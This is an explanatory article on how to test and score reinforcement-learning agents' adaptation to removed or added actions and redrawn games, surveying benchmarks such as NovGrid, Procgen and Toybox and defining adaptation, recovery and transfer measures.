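# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents adapt to removed or added actions and to new game appearances

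## Actions, observations and what counts as adapting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Researchers usually train and test an agent with one fixed list of actions, and often in a game whose graphics never change. A high score under these conditions doesn't show what the agent would do if someone removed one of its actions, added a new one, or redrew the game in other colours.

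### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The observation was the screen image, the action was a joystick move or button press, and the reward was the change in the game score.

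The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the set of states the environment can be in, the action set the agent chooses from, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the past information relevant to what comes next.

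An observation can contain less information than the state. One still frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues fed their network the last four frames. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the case where the observation and the state are the same as a simplification of a more general model, in which the agent gets only a partial or noisy view of the state. The difference matters for redrawn games because new graphics change the observations but not the underlying states.

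A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The return is the reward the agent collects from some moment until the end of the episode (one play of the game), with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Training aims at a policy π whose expected return is as high as possible:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over many episodes played with π, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has learned Q-values can act by choosing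 the action with the largest one.

### A small platform game

An invented game illustrates the three changes. The agent controls a figure that starts at the left edge of a level and earns 1 point for each coin and 10 for reaching a flag at the right edge. It has three actions: left, right, and jump, which carries the figure forward in the direction it faces. The ground has pits, and falling into one ends the episode. Some levels have a ramp that provides a longer route around the pit, while in others the agent can only cross by jumping.

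Suppose an agent has learned this game well and then loses jump. If the level has a ramp, the agent can still reach the flag, though it may rarely have taken that route because jumping was faster. Without a ramp, no player could reach the flag, and the best possible return falls to the value of the coins on the near side. The raw score after the change therefore reflects both the agent's failings and the game's new limits, so a fair score needs a comparison with an agent that never had jump.

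Suppose instead that a double jump is added while the agent is still training, and that it lets the agent reach high ledges with more coins on them. An agent that ignores the new action keeps its old score. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) call this response myopic in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, because it gives up any better return the new action makes possible. A tester wants to know whether the agent starts using the double jump, and how soon.

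The last change alters only the game's appearance. The sunny forest becomes a city at night, but the actions, the width of the pits and the positions of the coins stay the same.

In MDP terms, removing or adding actions changes the action set, while redrawing the game changes only the observations. The standard MDP has a fixed action set, as Chandak and colleagues point out, so strictly speaking each removal or addition produces a new MDP. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) model a changing agent as a sequence of such MDPs. They call addition "expansion" and removal "contraction", and they also include partial change, in which some actions are removed and others added, and complete change, in which no old action remains. They assume that the remaining actions keep their effects and rewards, so "right" still moves the figure right. Without that assumption,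 a test would measure two changes at once.

### Why a network depends on its action set

The policy is now usually a neural network whose final layer, the output layer, normally has one output for each action. For a game with K actions, Mnih and colleagues gave the network K outputs, each predicting the Q-value of one action. K ranged from 4 to 18 across their games. They chose this design for speed, because a single pass through the network computes the values of all the actions, whereas feeding the action in as an extra input would take a separate pass for each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation with Macro Actions and Topological Maps* (2025) observes that in most standard methods the number of actions is still "hard-coded in the number of output neurons".

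For the platform game this means three outputs. At the edge of a pit, a trained policy might put a probability of 0.05 on left, 0.10 on right and 0.85 on jump. Removing jump from the game changes nothing inside the network, which goes on giving it 0.85. If the game simply ignores the dead button, the figure stands still on 85 steps out of 100, and when it does move it is twice as likely to walk into the pit as to turn back. (Testers can prevent the standing still by masking, that is, by setting the removed action's probability to zero and rescaling the rest.)

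The double jump poses the opposite problem, because the network has no fourth output and so cannot select the new action, however useful it might be. Someone has to enlarge the output layer first. Pan and colleagues do so by adding outputs with random initial weights and holding the old outputs' weights fixed. *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that ordinary networks need retraining when the action set grows, because the number of parameters changes. An unmodified network's failure to double-jump is therefore due to its architecture and is very little evidence of what it learned.

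Some designs avoid this dependence, however. In the 2025 navigation work, the agent's map grows as it explores, and so does the list of places it can choose to go. The network takes images of one candidate destination as a second input and has a single output, the value of that destination. It runs once for each candidate. This design can handle any number of actions, but it needs a usable description of each one and requires the extra computation that Mnih and colleagues wanted to avoid.

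### Action labels and action concepts

Each output of a standard network corresponds to a label, a number or button whose only meaning is what the game does when it receives it. Suppose a platform game assigns jump to button 5 of a controller, and a space game assigns the ship's gun to the same button. An agent that moves from the first game to the second with its network unchanged will fire at obstacles it would previously have jumped over. The label is the same in both games, but the action concept, meaning what the action does, is different. If a second platform game assigns jump to button 2, the concept stays the same and the label changes.

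The Atari games show both problems. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run them, has a full list of 18 actions, in which 1 is "fire", 2 is "up" and 5 is "down". By default, most games use a shorter list that leaves out actions with no effect, and Gym's *Atari* documentation page warns that the numbering then differs. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists four actions for Breakout (do nothing, fire, left and right), so 2 is a sideways move there. Experimenters can make the numbers agree by using the full list in every game, but its names describe joystick and button inputs, whose effects vary between games. For example, "fire" shoots a gun in Elevator Action but puts the ball into play in Breakout.

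So saying that two games "share their actions" can mean that the action labels match or that the actions have the same meaning. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) says a policy can be moved between games if their action sets are identical, or if the actions are represented in a way that allows one set to be mapped to the other. Games with identical labels can satisfy that condition, but the agent can still choose the wrong action if a label means something different in the new game. *IPR-1* (2025) aims for transfer through action meanings that recur across thousands of game worlds, and uses a shared keyboard-and-mouse interface for games that were built separately.

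### Adaptation budgets

An agent's adaptation budget is what it may use to adjust after a change. In a zero-shot test, it may use nothing, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and scoring begins at once. In an in-context test, the weights also stay fixed, but the agent may use recent experience or examples held in its memory or input, for instance by pressing an unfamiliar button and observing what happens. In a fine-tuning test, training resumes and the weights change.

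Zero-shot tests are easy to set up for a removed action or a redrawn game. They make little sense for a new action unless the agent gets outside information about it, because nothing in the agent's past indicates what the action does. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, supply that information as recordings of each action's behaviour, collected separately from the task. They compare this to a cook who inspects an unfamiliar blade, sees that it is sharp and later picks it to cut vegetables. This kind of test involves no retraining, but the stated budget should include the recordings because the agent had them to work with.

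An agent adapting in context needs time to try its actions before they change. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) reports that the researchers first planned to let their model learn about its actions by trying them out. They dropped the plan because every move immediately changed the list of available actions, leaving no time to experiment. If a test changed the platform game's buttons every few steps, an in-context learner would fail for the same reason, and the failure would reveal little about how well it learns.

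Fine-tuning shows most clearly why the budget should be stated. Karttunen, Kanervisto and colleagues (2020), in *From Video Game to Real Robot*, trained agents to find a red pillar in a room of the shooter game Doom with four actions, then moved them to a version with 24 finer-grained ones. They replaced the output layer and trained only that layer. With a learning method based on Q-values, these agents solved the task efficiently after about 15,000 to 20,000 steps, against 30,000 to 40,000 for agents that started from scratch. Both kinds of agent succeed by 40,000 steps, so a test at that point alone could suggest that the earlier training had not helped. Testing before any retraining could suggest that nothing had carried over, because the new output layer would still be random.

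The number of retraining steps is not quite enough to measure adaptation, because final success rates can also differ. When Karttunen and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only the output layer, the final success rate averaged 100% for one of their three original agents but only 59% and 54% for the other two, far below the 99.5% of agents trained from scratch. They also disabled some of the four original actions. With 20,000 steps of retraining, an agent coped with losing a turn or the backward move, but not with losing "move forward". This is good evidence about relearning, but it does not show what the agent would have done in its first seconds without the action.

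### A new level, a new appearance, a new game

People call many kinds of change "a new environment", but the differences between them matter for testing. A level is one layout of a game. A new level of the platform game moves the pits and coins but keeps the same rules, buttons and drawing style. Many games generate their levels at random, and Murphy treats such levels as a family of related MDPs drawn from one distribution. Coping with an unseen level is therefore different from coping with an unfamiliar moment in a level the agent has practised on.

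A new appearance keeps the layout and changes the drawings. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (2018) describes thousands of possible "games" with identical rules and different graphics, which are strictly one game with many appearances. The experiment retrained two parts of the network for the new appearance, so its result, much faster learning the second time, counts as fine-tuning. One of the two appearances was also harder than the other, because two of the network's visual filters corresponded to a single type of object. Redrawing a game can evidently change its difficulty without changing its rules, so testers have to check for this. Some benchmarks, such as the Procgen collection of generated games, vary layout and drawings together, so testers can't tell from a drop in score alone which change caused it.

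A new game has different rules, and usually different goals and graphics, but it may share action concepts with an old one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gives the example of Space Invaders and Demon Attack, where a spaceship at the bottom of the screen shoots at incoming enemies. Even so, most earlier work on the Atari games trained a separate agent for each game. If an agent that has mastered Space Invaders does badly at Demon Attack, the cause could be the way the new enemies move, the new graphics or a different numbering of the buttons. A test meant to isolate one of these has to keep the others the same.

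## Why there is no standard test of adaptation

Few of the games that researchers use let a tester remove actions, add actions or change the game's appearance while keeping everything else the same. Part of the reason is that the best-known collection of games was built around a different question, and part is that a fair comparison takes many extra training runs. Since 2022, several groups have published benchmarks (shared tasks with a common way of scoring) that change a game after an agent has learned it, so whether a standard test is still missing depends on what one expects it to include.

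### The Atari tradition

Researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment, which offers about 60 games, to measure general competence. They usually train a separate agent for each game and score it on that same game, so the results reflect the generality of the training method rather than of any one agent. An agent may train on Breakout for 200 million frames, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* equates to about 38 days of play, and never see a version with a missing button or a redrawn wall.

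In the original protocol, researchers tuned the training algorithm's settings on five games and then applied them to the held-out games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that this practice has become less common and that many papers now use the same games for tuning and evaluation. Even the original split tested only whether the settings carried over, since a new agent started from scratch in each held-out game.

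The early Atari software was also fully deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* uses the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it with occasional random variations, to show how far an agent could exploit this. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, the deep Q-network that grew out of Mnih and colleagues' work. The remedy was "sticky actions", a setting that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. The Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's only to 3,123. Sticky actions are good at exposing memorization, but agents train with them from the start, so they don't test whether an agent can adapt to a change.

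The same software release added selectable game modes, some of which change the rules or introduce new actions. These modes are the closest thing in the Atari collection to a test of adaptation. They are meant for transfer experiments, but the collection doesn't specify a test.

### Interfaces with a fixed action set

Benchmarks define their action sets in a way that makes them awkward to change later. In Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between agents and environments, each environment declares the format of its observations and the actions it accepts. A training program normally reads this declaration once and builds the network's output layer to match. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building2Building* that no equivalent standard exists for a family of environments whose action sets differ, so each new transfer method defines its own interface.

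Some designers give every game the same list of actions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) gave all 16 Procgen games the same 15 actions so that one training program could handle them all. In some games, a few of these actions do nothing. If a tester removed one of them, the agent would appear to adapt perfectly, but the test would not show whether it can adapt.

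The starting list of actions can also differ between papers that use the same game. Castro notes that the shorter default list for the shooting game Phoenix has 8 of the 18 Atari actions. In the full list, "left", "up-left" and "down-left" all move the ship left, so removing "left" leaves two exact substitutes. The shorter list doesn't include those substitutes. Two groups could therefore both report removing "left" in Phoenix but have run quite different tests.

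### Games that testers cannot edit

Removing an action from an Atari game doesn't require its source code, because a small program between the agent and the game can block the button. Adding an action or redrawing an enemy requires changing the game itself, and its source code is not available. Researchers can either overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs, as in the HackAtari collection of game variants, or rewrite the game from scratch.

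Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) took the second route in *Toybox*, rewriting Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. A tester can pause a game, edit its state, such as an enemy's position, and resume play. They had no code or formal specification to copy, so they had to infer the rules, and even the Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. To check their copies, they trained 30 agents per game on the originals and on the new versions. Scores and rankings were broadly similar, although their Space Invaders has only the first level.

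An early removal test used Amidar, a game in which the player can jump past enemies and the original enemies always walk the same fixed loops. With the enemies in their usual starting places, an agent without jump scored about as well as before. The researchers then placed the enemies close to the player and changed the rules for how they move, and without jump the player died quickly. Removing jump therefore looked harmless or fatal depending on whether the player needed it. The experiment followed a single trained agent, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows why a tester might want to edit the game as well as block the action. Rewriting games takes a lot of work, though, since three games took a dedicated project and the Atari collection has about 60.

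### One paper, one test

Researchers who do change the action set tend to build their own experiments. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026), an agent moves around a 9×9 grid and gains a "jump" action at episode 300 of 400. The evidence that it learned to use jump is a map of its Q-values, which shows a better route than an ordinary learner found. The paper's headline figure, a 1.7-fold gain in learning efficiency, comes from a separate experiment in which the goal moved and the actions stayed the same.

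*When Actions Disappear* (2026) uses variants of Leduc poker, a very small version of the card game. A second program, the adversary, learns which of the player's actions to remove, and its choices reduced the player's reward by up to 4.8 times more than random removal did. The 1.7 figure compares numbers of training steps instead, and Karttunen and colleagues' Doom results are success rates after retraining. The three results cannot be put on one scale to determine which agent adapted best.

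*Procedural Content Generation* (Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat, 2021) surveyed 270 papers on transfer, the use of what an agent learned in one task to help it with another. The action set differed between tasks in 43 of them. Most papers used their own version of a problem, often a small grid maze, and compared the new method with their own baseline. The survey sorted the reported gains into four kinds: reaching a set score sooner, starting the new task at a higher score, collecting more reward in total, and ending with a higher score. Only 27 papers showed all four. Other groups could rarely rerun an experiment with a different measure, because only 15 papers published their source code.

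Using a shared set of games doesn't make a test standard either. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later method built on it, on different subsets of the Atari games, and the ranking depended heavily on the subset. Software libraries also differ in when they end an episode by default, and this choice alone can change the reported scores a great deal. Two popular libraries end the episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over.

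### The cost of a fair comparison

As the platform game showed, a fair removal test needs a reference agent, one that never had the action. Cobbe and colleagues put one training run on a Procgen game's easy setting at about 3 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work for one graphics processor. Suppose a tester removes five different actions, one at a time, from each of the 16 games. Results vary with the random numbers that start each run, so the tester trains every reference agent three times with different seeds:

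5 removals × 16 games × 3 seeds = 240 runs

240 runs × 3 GPU-hours = 720 GPU-hours

Training the reference agents would take 720 GPU-hours, or 30 days on one GPU. The agents under test need only 16 × 3 = 48 runs, or 144 GPU-hours, because each trained agent can be tested on all five removals. The references thus need five times as much compute as the agents under test. On the hard setting, a run takes about 24 GPU-hours and the references take 5,760. Removing each of the 15 actions in turn would triple the compute for the references on either setting. Faster hardware would shorten the runs but would not change the ratio of reference runs to test-agent runs.

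If everyone agreed on the same five removals, one group could train the reference agents once and publish their scores. Without an agreement, each group has to train them again or leave them out. Ordinary Atari scores had a similar problem. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* lists the resources needed to rerun older methods as one reason authors compared their results with published numbers from different protocols.

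### The argument for generated benchmarks

Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues concluded from their survey that transfer research needs benchmarks generated by a program. They argued that transfer had worked mainly between closely related tasks, but that the field had no agreed way to measure how closely related two tasks are. Most experiments moved an agent between a few fixed tasks, so a success showed only that those tasks were similar enough. A generator with adjustable settings could produce an almost unlimited number of tasks and gradually increase the differences between them. Researchers could then measure how different two tasks can become before an agent's earlier training stops helping.

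This seems right for properties that vary by degrees, such as the width of the pits in the platform game or the number of coins. It is less convincing for actions, which are either available or not. The number of missing actions is also a poor measure of how hard the game has become, because losing "left" barely affects the platform agent, while losing "jump" can put the flag out of reach. A generator could still help by producing levels that a player can finish without the missing action, but existing generators don't necessarily do so. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, but that estimate is for a player with all the actions.

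### Three benchmarks that change a learned task

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. The tester chooses a training episode at which the world changes, and training then continues. The agent doesn't know when the change will come and can discover it only through experience, according to a later account of the system, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025). NovGrid comes with 11 changes. Some make the best route longer (a door now needs two keys), some make it shorter (lava becomes harmless), and others don't change its length (a different key opens the door).

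Several of NovGrid's 11 ready-made changes alter what an action does. For example, "forward" may move the agent two squares, or the agent may have to give the pick-up command twice. But none of them removes or adds an action, because the number of actions always stays the same. A user could probably write an approximation of either, since the design allows an action to lose its effect or a previously useless one to gain an effect.

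NovGrid measures four things: the agent's score relative to a random agent immediately after the change, its score after one more episode, the number of steps until its performance levels off, and the level it finally reaches. Balloch and colleagues tested these measures using a standard learning algorithm, PPO, and one change, the swapped key. After 500,000 steps of training, the agent's score dropped to 0.05 when the key changed (a random agent scores 0). It rose to 0.22 after one episode and levelled off at about 0.8 some 300,000 steps later. These results show that the measures work, but they can't be used to rank methods because they cover only one algorithm and one change.

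*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader range of over 60 tasks, mostly in robotics and control. The software can disturb what the agent observes, the action it sends, or the environment itself, for example by changing gravity or the length of a robot's torso. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and the tester can apply it throughout training or only afterwards. The usual measure is the return. In one experiment, the researchers added random noise to the actions of a simulated running robot, and the scores of standard algorithms fell quickly, especially when the noise appeared only at test time.

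A noisy action is still available, though, and the agent can often go on doing roughly what it did before. The part of the software that alters actions could in principle block one motor completely, which would count as removing an action. The main experiments use noise instead because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness, or how well a policy performs under disturbance, rather than how quickly an agent finds a different way to do the task.

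*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) changes the task in the middle of an episode. Its first environment is MiniGrid's key-and-door puzzle. If the agent goes too many steps without moving, the key stops working and a new tile appears that unlocks the door when the agent steps on it. If the agent stays still for longer, the grid grows, for instance from 4×4 to 6×6, and the agent returns to the start. The software records the agent's position, the state of the door and the number of idle steps, but the paper defines no adaptation score and reports no experiments with agents.

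The trigger also makes agents' scores hard to compare. An agent that walks straight to the key never sets off the change, while one that pauses does, so their scores could come from different tasks. An agent that paces back and forth wouldn't set off the change either, because it keeps moving.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The table compares these benchmarks with several others. CREATE is the collection of tool puzzles that Jain and colleagues built to test how agents handle unfamiliar actions, and Pan and colleagues' benchmark tests agents whose capabilities grow and shrink. COOM is a sequence of tasks in Doom, and ARC-AGI-3 is a 2026 collection of unfamiliar games. "Addition" means that the agent keeps training with the new action, and "unseen actions" means that it must use actions it never trained with. "Partly" means that a benchmark mixes the change with others, or that its software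 allows the change but includes no test of it.

| Benchmark | Removal | Addition | Unseen actions | Appearance change | New game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Procgen | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Toybox | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| HackAtari | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| NovGrid | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
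| AbideGym | No | No | No | No | No |
| CREATE | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues' benchmark | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| COOM | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Building2Building | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

AbideGym changes the rules and the grid size, which none of the five columns covers, so its row is empty. Of the 2026 benchmarks, Building2Building appears to cover the most columns, since it tests agents with fewer controls, with more controls and in other kinds of building. But it simulates heating and ventilation, so it has no game graphics to change.

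One can read the table as showing that no adequate test exists. No benchmark has a plain "yes" in more than two columns, and the entries come from settings as different as Atari games, robot simulators and office heating. An agent built for one usually needs a new network to run in another, so researchers can't combine them to test whether an agent that copes well with a lost action also copes well with new graphics. Researchers also keep reporting the gap. Gu and colleagues complained in 2025 of evaluation in "distinct, one-off environments", and Taboga and colleagues wrote in 2026 that much work on transfer still relies on custom setups that are hard to reproduce.

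The table can also be read as showing that the parts of a standard test exist but researchers haven't agreed on how to use them. Every column has at least one "yes", and several "partly" entries could be improved with modest programming. Publishing another benchmark doesn't by itself solve this, and there is some evidence that new ones go unnoticed. AbideGym and the earlier NovGrid both modify MiniGrid, yet Aryan and colleagues don't cite NovGrid in the AbideGym paper. Taboga and colleagues' list of nine main benchmarks for generalization omits NovGrid, Robust-Gymnasium and AbideGym.

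The two readings fit different changes. Adding a useful action to an existing game takes real development work, and a single benchmark for all five changes would have to be largely new. A test of removed actions is much closer to ready. On Procgen, it would need no new game, only a published list of the actions to remove, a stated adaptation budget, an agreed score and someone willing to run the reference agents for the required 720 GPU-hours.

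## How adaptation is scored

Testers can compare the tested agent with a reference agent trained from scratch under the changed conditions. This lets them work out how much of the tested agent's drop in return comes from the game being harder and how much from its failure to adapt.

### Splitting the drop in two

The total drop is the old return minus the tested agent's return after the change. It has two parts:

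total drop = (old return − reference return) + (reference return − tested agent's return)

The first part is the extra difficulty of the changed game, and the second is the agent's failure to adapt. The adaptation score puts the result on a scale that doesn't depend on how many points a game awards:

adaptation score = (tested − random) / (reference − random)

Here "random" is the return of an agent that picks its actions at random, and all three returns come from the game after the change. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than random play and 1 if it does as well as the reference agent.

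Suppose an agent in the platform game averages a return of 10 before it loses the jump action and 4 afterwards, and that without jump the reference agent averages 7 and a random agent averages 1. Of the 6-point drop, 3 points come from added difficulty (10 − 7) and 3 from the agent's failure to adapt (7 − 4). Its adaptation score is (4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.5. The table shows this case and three other invented ones.

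| Case | Before | After | Reference | Random | Added difficulty | Failure to adapt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump removed | 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Jump removed, reference undertrained | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Jump removed, reference close to random | 10 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Double jump added, agent ignores it | 10 | 10 | 14 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 0.69 |

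If the reference agent is undertrained, the tested agent's score rises to 0.75 even though it plays exactly as before. Testers can check for undertraining by training the reference agent longer and seeing whether its return still rises. This can take a lot of training. For two Procgen games with no obvious maximum score, Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent for 8 billion steps, 40 times their usual amount, to estimate the best practical return. The reference agent should also use the same learning algorithm and network as the tested agent, or the score will partly reflect differences between algorithms.

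A reference agent might barely beat random play on levels where no agent can cross the pit. The score is then very unstable, because half a point of extra return, which could easily be luck, would raise it from 0.5 to 1.5. It seems best to leave such levels out of the average and report their raw returns, using a cut-off chosen before anyone has seen the tested agent's results.

In the double-jump case the return doesn't fall, but the split shows that the game became 4 points easier and the agent missed all 4. Scores above 1 are possible and aren't necessarily errors, because the agent may have learned something in earlier training that the reference agent never discovered.

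If the agent continues training after the change, its return from before the change may be too low a baseline, since the agent might have kept improving anyway. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore also runs each algorithm without the change. Its agents trained in a 30×30 grid world for 400 episodes, and one part of the world changed after episode 250. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate over the whole run was 0.616, against 0.687 without the change. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes entirely from the last 150, where it averages about 19 percentage points. Comparing the two runs shows how much performance the agent lost because of the change, but not how much of that loss was avoidable, so testers still need a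 reference agent.

### Measuring recovery over time

An adaptation score also depends on when the tester takes it. The immediate return is the agent's return in the changed game before it has learned anything there. *NovelGym* (2024), a platform for testing agents in open-ended worlds, subtracts it from the return before the change, while Wibowo and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a drop is negative. Papers also define "resilience" differently. Balloch and colleagues measure it relative to a random agent, so a high number is good. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* defines it as the gap between the agent's best earlier performance and its performance after the change, which makes a high number bad.

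The number of steps to recover depends on the chosen target. Wibowo and colleagues set the same target for all algorithms, such as 90% of the possible range, and record when the agent first reaches it after its lowest point. If the agent never reaches it, they record the full length of the observation period, so that value means "not recovered". When an action is missing, the target should be based on the reference agent's return. In the invented example, 90% of the old return is 9, but even the reference agent gets only 7. A target 90% of the way from the random return to the reference return would be 6.4.

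The area under the recovery curve captures both how fast and how far an agent recovers. If s₁, s₂, … , sₙ are the adaptation scores at n evenly spaced checkpoints after the change, then

area = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 at four checkpoints, and another scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Both finish at 0.9, but the areas under their curves, calculated as average scores, are 0.75 and 0.45. If the test continued and both agents kept scoring 0.9, the two areas would move closer together, so the definition of the measure has to include the length of the test.

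Wibowo and colleagues also combine several measures into one "shift adaptation score". They take an average of the agent's performance after the change and at the end of the period, and divide it by

1 + (T/H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)

where T is the recovery time, H the length of the period, E the performance at the end, and G the gain from the lowest point to the end. Performance runs from 0 to 1. This divisor has some odd effects. If an agent finishes at E = 1, the last factor is zero and the recovery time makes no difference to it. And if two agents take equally long to reach the same final level, the one that fell further has the larger gain and so gets the smaller penalty. The average performance in the numerator offsets this to some extent, but the separate measures are easier to interpret.

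### Forward transfer and forgetting

Some tests take an agent through a sequence of tasks, such as the platform game with jump and then without it. Pan and colleagues write p(i, j) for the agent's normalized return on task j after it has trained on task i. For N tasks, they define

forgetting: F(i) = 1/(i − 1) × Σ [ p(i − 1, j) − p(i, j) ], summed over the earlier tasks j = 1, … , i − 1

forward transfer: T(i) = 1/(N − i) × Σ [ p(i, j) − p(i − 1, j) ], summed over the later tasks j = i + 1, … , N

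Forgetting is the drop in return on earlier tasks after the agent trains on task i. Forward transfer is the rise in return on later tasks that the agent hasn't trained on yet. The final figures are averages over the task sequence.

Suppose an untrained agent scores 0.1 in a game without the jump action. After training with jump, it scores 0.9 with jump and 0.5 without. It then trains without jump, and its score with jump falls to 0.6. Forward transfer is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and forgetting is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

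Both measures should be read alongside the agent's returns, because an agent thatTask learning has barely improved can show little forgetting. In Pan and colleagues' tests on the Procgen game BigFish, one method showed almost no forgetting but averaged a return of 1.5, against about 25 for an agent with constant access to all the action sets. Forward transfer measures only the head start that earlier training gives an agent on a later task, so it would have missed the faster learning of Karttunen and colleagues' Doom agents. Average forward transfer also depends on the length of the sequence. If the first task already raises the return on all the later ones, the second can add little, which lowers the average.

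### Fixed scales and changed actions

Many benchmarks normalize returns with constants that someone worked out once for each game. Procgen uses

normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the agent's return. R_min is not the return of a random agent. Cobbe and colleagues obtained it by training an agent that couldn't see the screen, to find out what score is trivially achievable. For 11 of the 16 games, R_max is simply the highest possible return. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend this scale over the common practice of dividing by the return of the PPO algorithm, because that practice produces very large values in a few games, which then dominate the average.

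This advice works for unchanged games, but the constants R_min and R_max describe play with the full action set. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs right towards a coin, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. Suppose that, with the jump action removed, the reference agent gets a return of 6 and a random agent gets 1 (these figures are again invented). A tested agent that gets 5 would have a normalized return of 0, as if it had learned nothing, but an adaptation score of 0.8.

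Testers also have to measure the random agent again after removing an action, because the removal changes how it plays. In the platform game, random play wastes many steps walking left. Without "left", every remaining action moves the figure towards the flag, so the random agent's return could rise. If the formula still used the old random return, the tested agent's score would include points that now take no skill. A change in appearance alone doesn't affect a random agent, because it ignores the screen. If its return shifts by more than chance after a redrawing, the new version must have changed the rules too.

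### The adaptation frontier

Another approach is to look for the largest change an agent can cope with. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, do this for environments with numerical settings. One is CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the settings include the length of the pole and the friction on the cart. Their "adaptation frontier" is the boundary between settings to which the agent can adapt through further training and settings to which it can't. They find it as follows:

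1. Train the agent on the original settings.
2. Change the settings and continue training for up to half the original training time. Do this three times with different seeds. The agent has adapted if, in most of these runs, its return is no more than 20% below the original level. In CartPole, that means at least 380 points, because 475 counts as solving the task.
3. Make the settings harder in large jumps until the agent fails to adapt.
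4. Pick one setting and try the value halfway between a success and a failure. Repeat until a success and a failure lie very close together, for example 5% apart. This pair marks one point on the frontier.
5. Repeat the search from other combinations of settings, then fill in the untested combinations from their neighbours.

The main result is the "adaptation volume", the share of all combinations of settings to which the agent adapts. The "anti-regression volume" is the share of those combinations for which the agent, after adapting, still performs within 5% of its old level on the original settings. With two settings, the method also maps where the agent succeeds and fails.

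Biagiola and Tonella compared three algorithms, PPO, DQN and SAC, on four simple control tasks. When they varied pole length and friction in CartPole, PPO adapted to 29% of the combinations, DQN to 27% and SAC to 12%. PPO's lead over DQN means little, because the standard deviation of its figure across five repetitions was about 30% of its value. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, PPO again had the largest adaptation volume, but it kept its old skill in only 55% of that region, compared with about 80% for the other two. Doubling the retraining time for the weakest algorithm in each task increased its adaptation volume by 35% on average, so a frontier depends on how long the agent is allowed to retrain.

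The method measures success against the old return and has no reference agent. No algorithm adapted to a pole eight times the original length, but perhaps no agent could have balanced it, even one trained from scratch. The lack of a reference agent matters even more when actions are removed, because removing them often lowers the best possible return.

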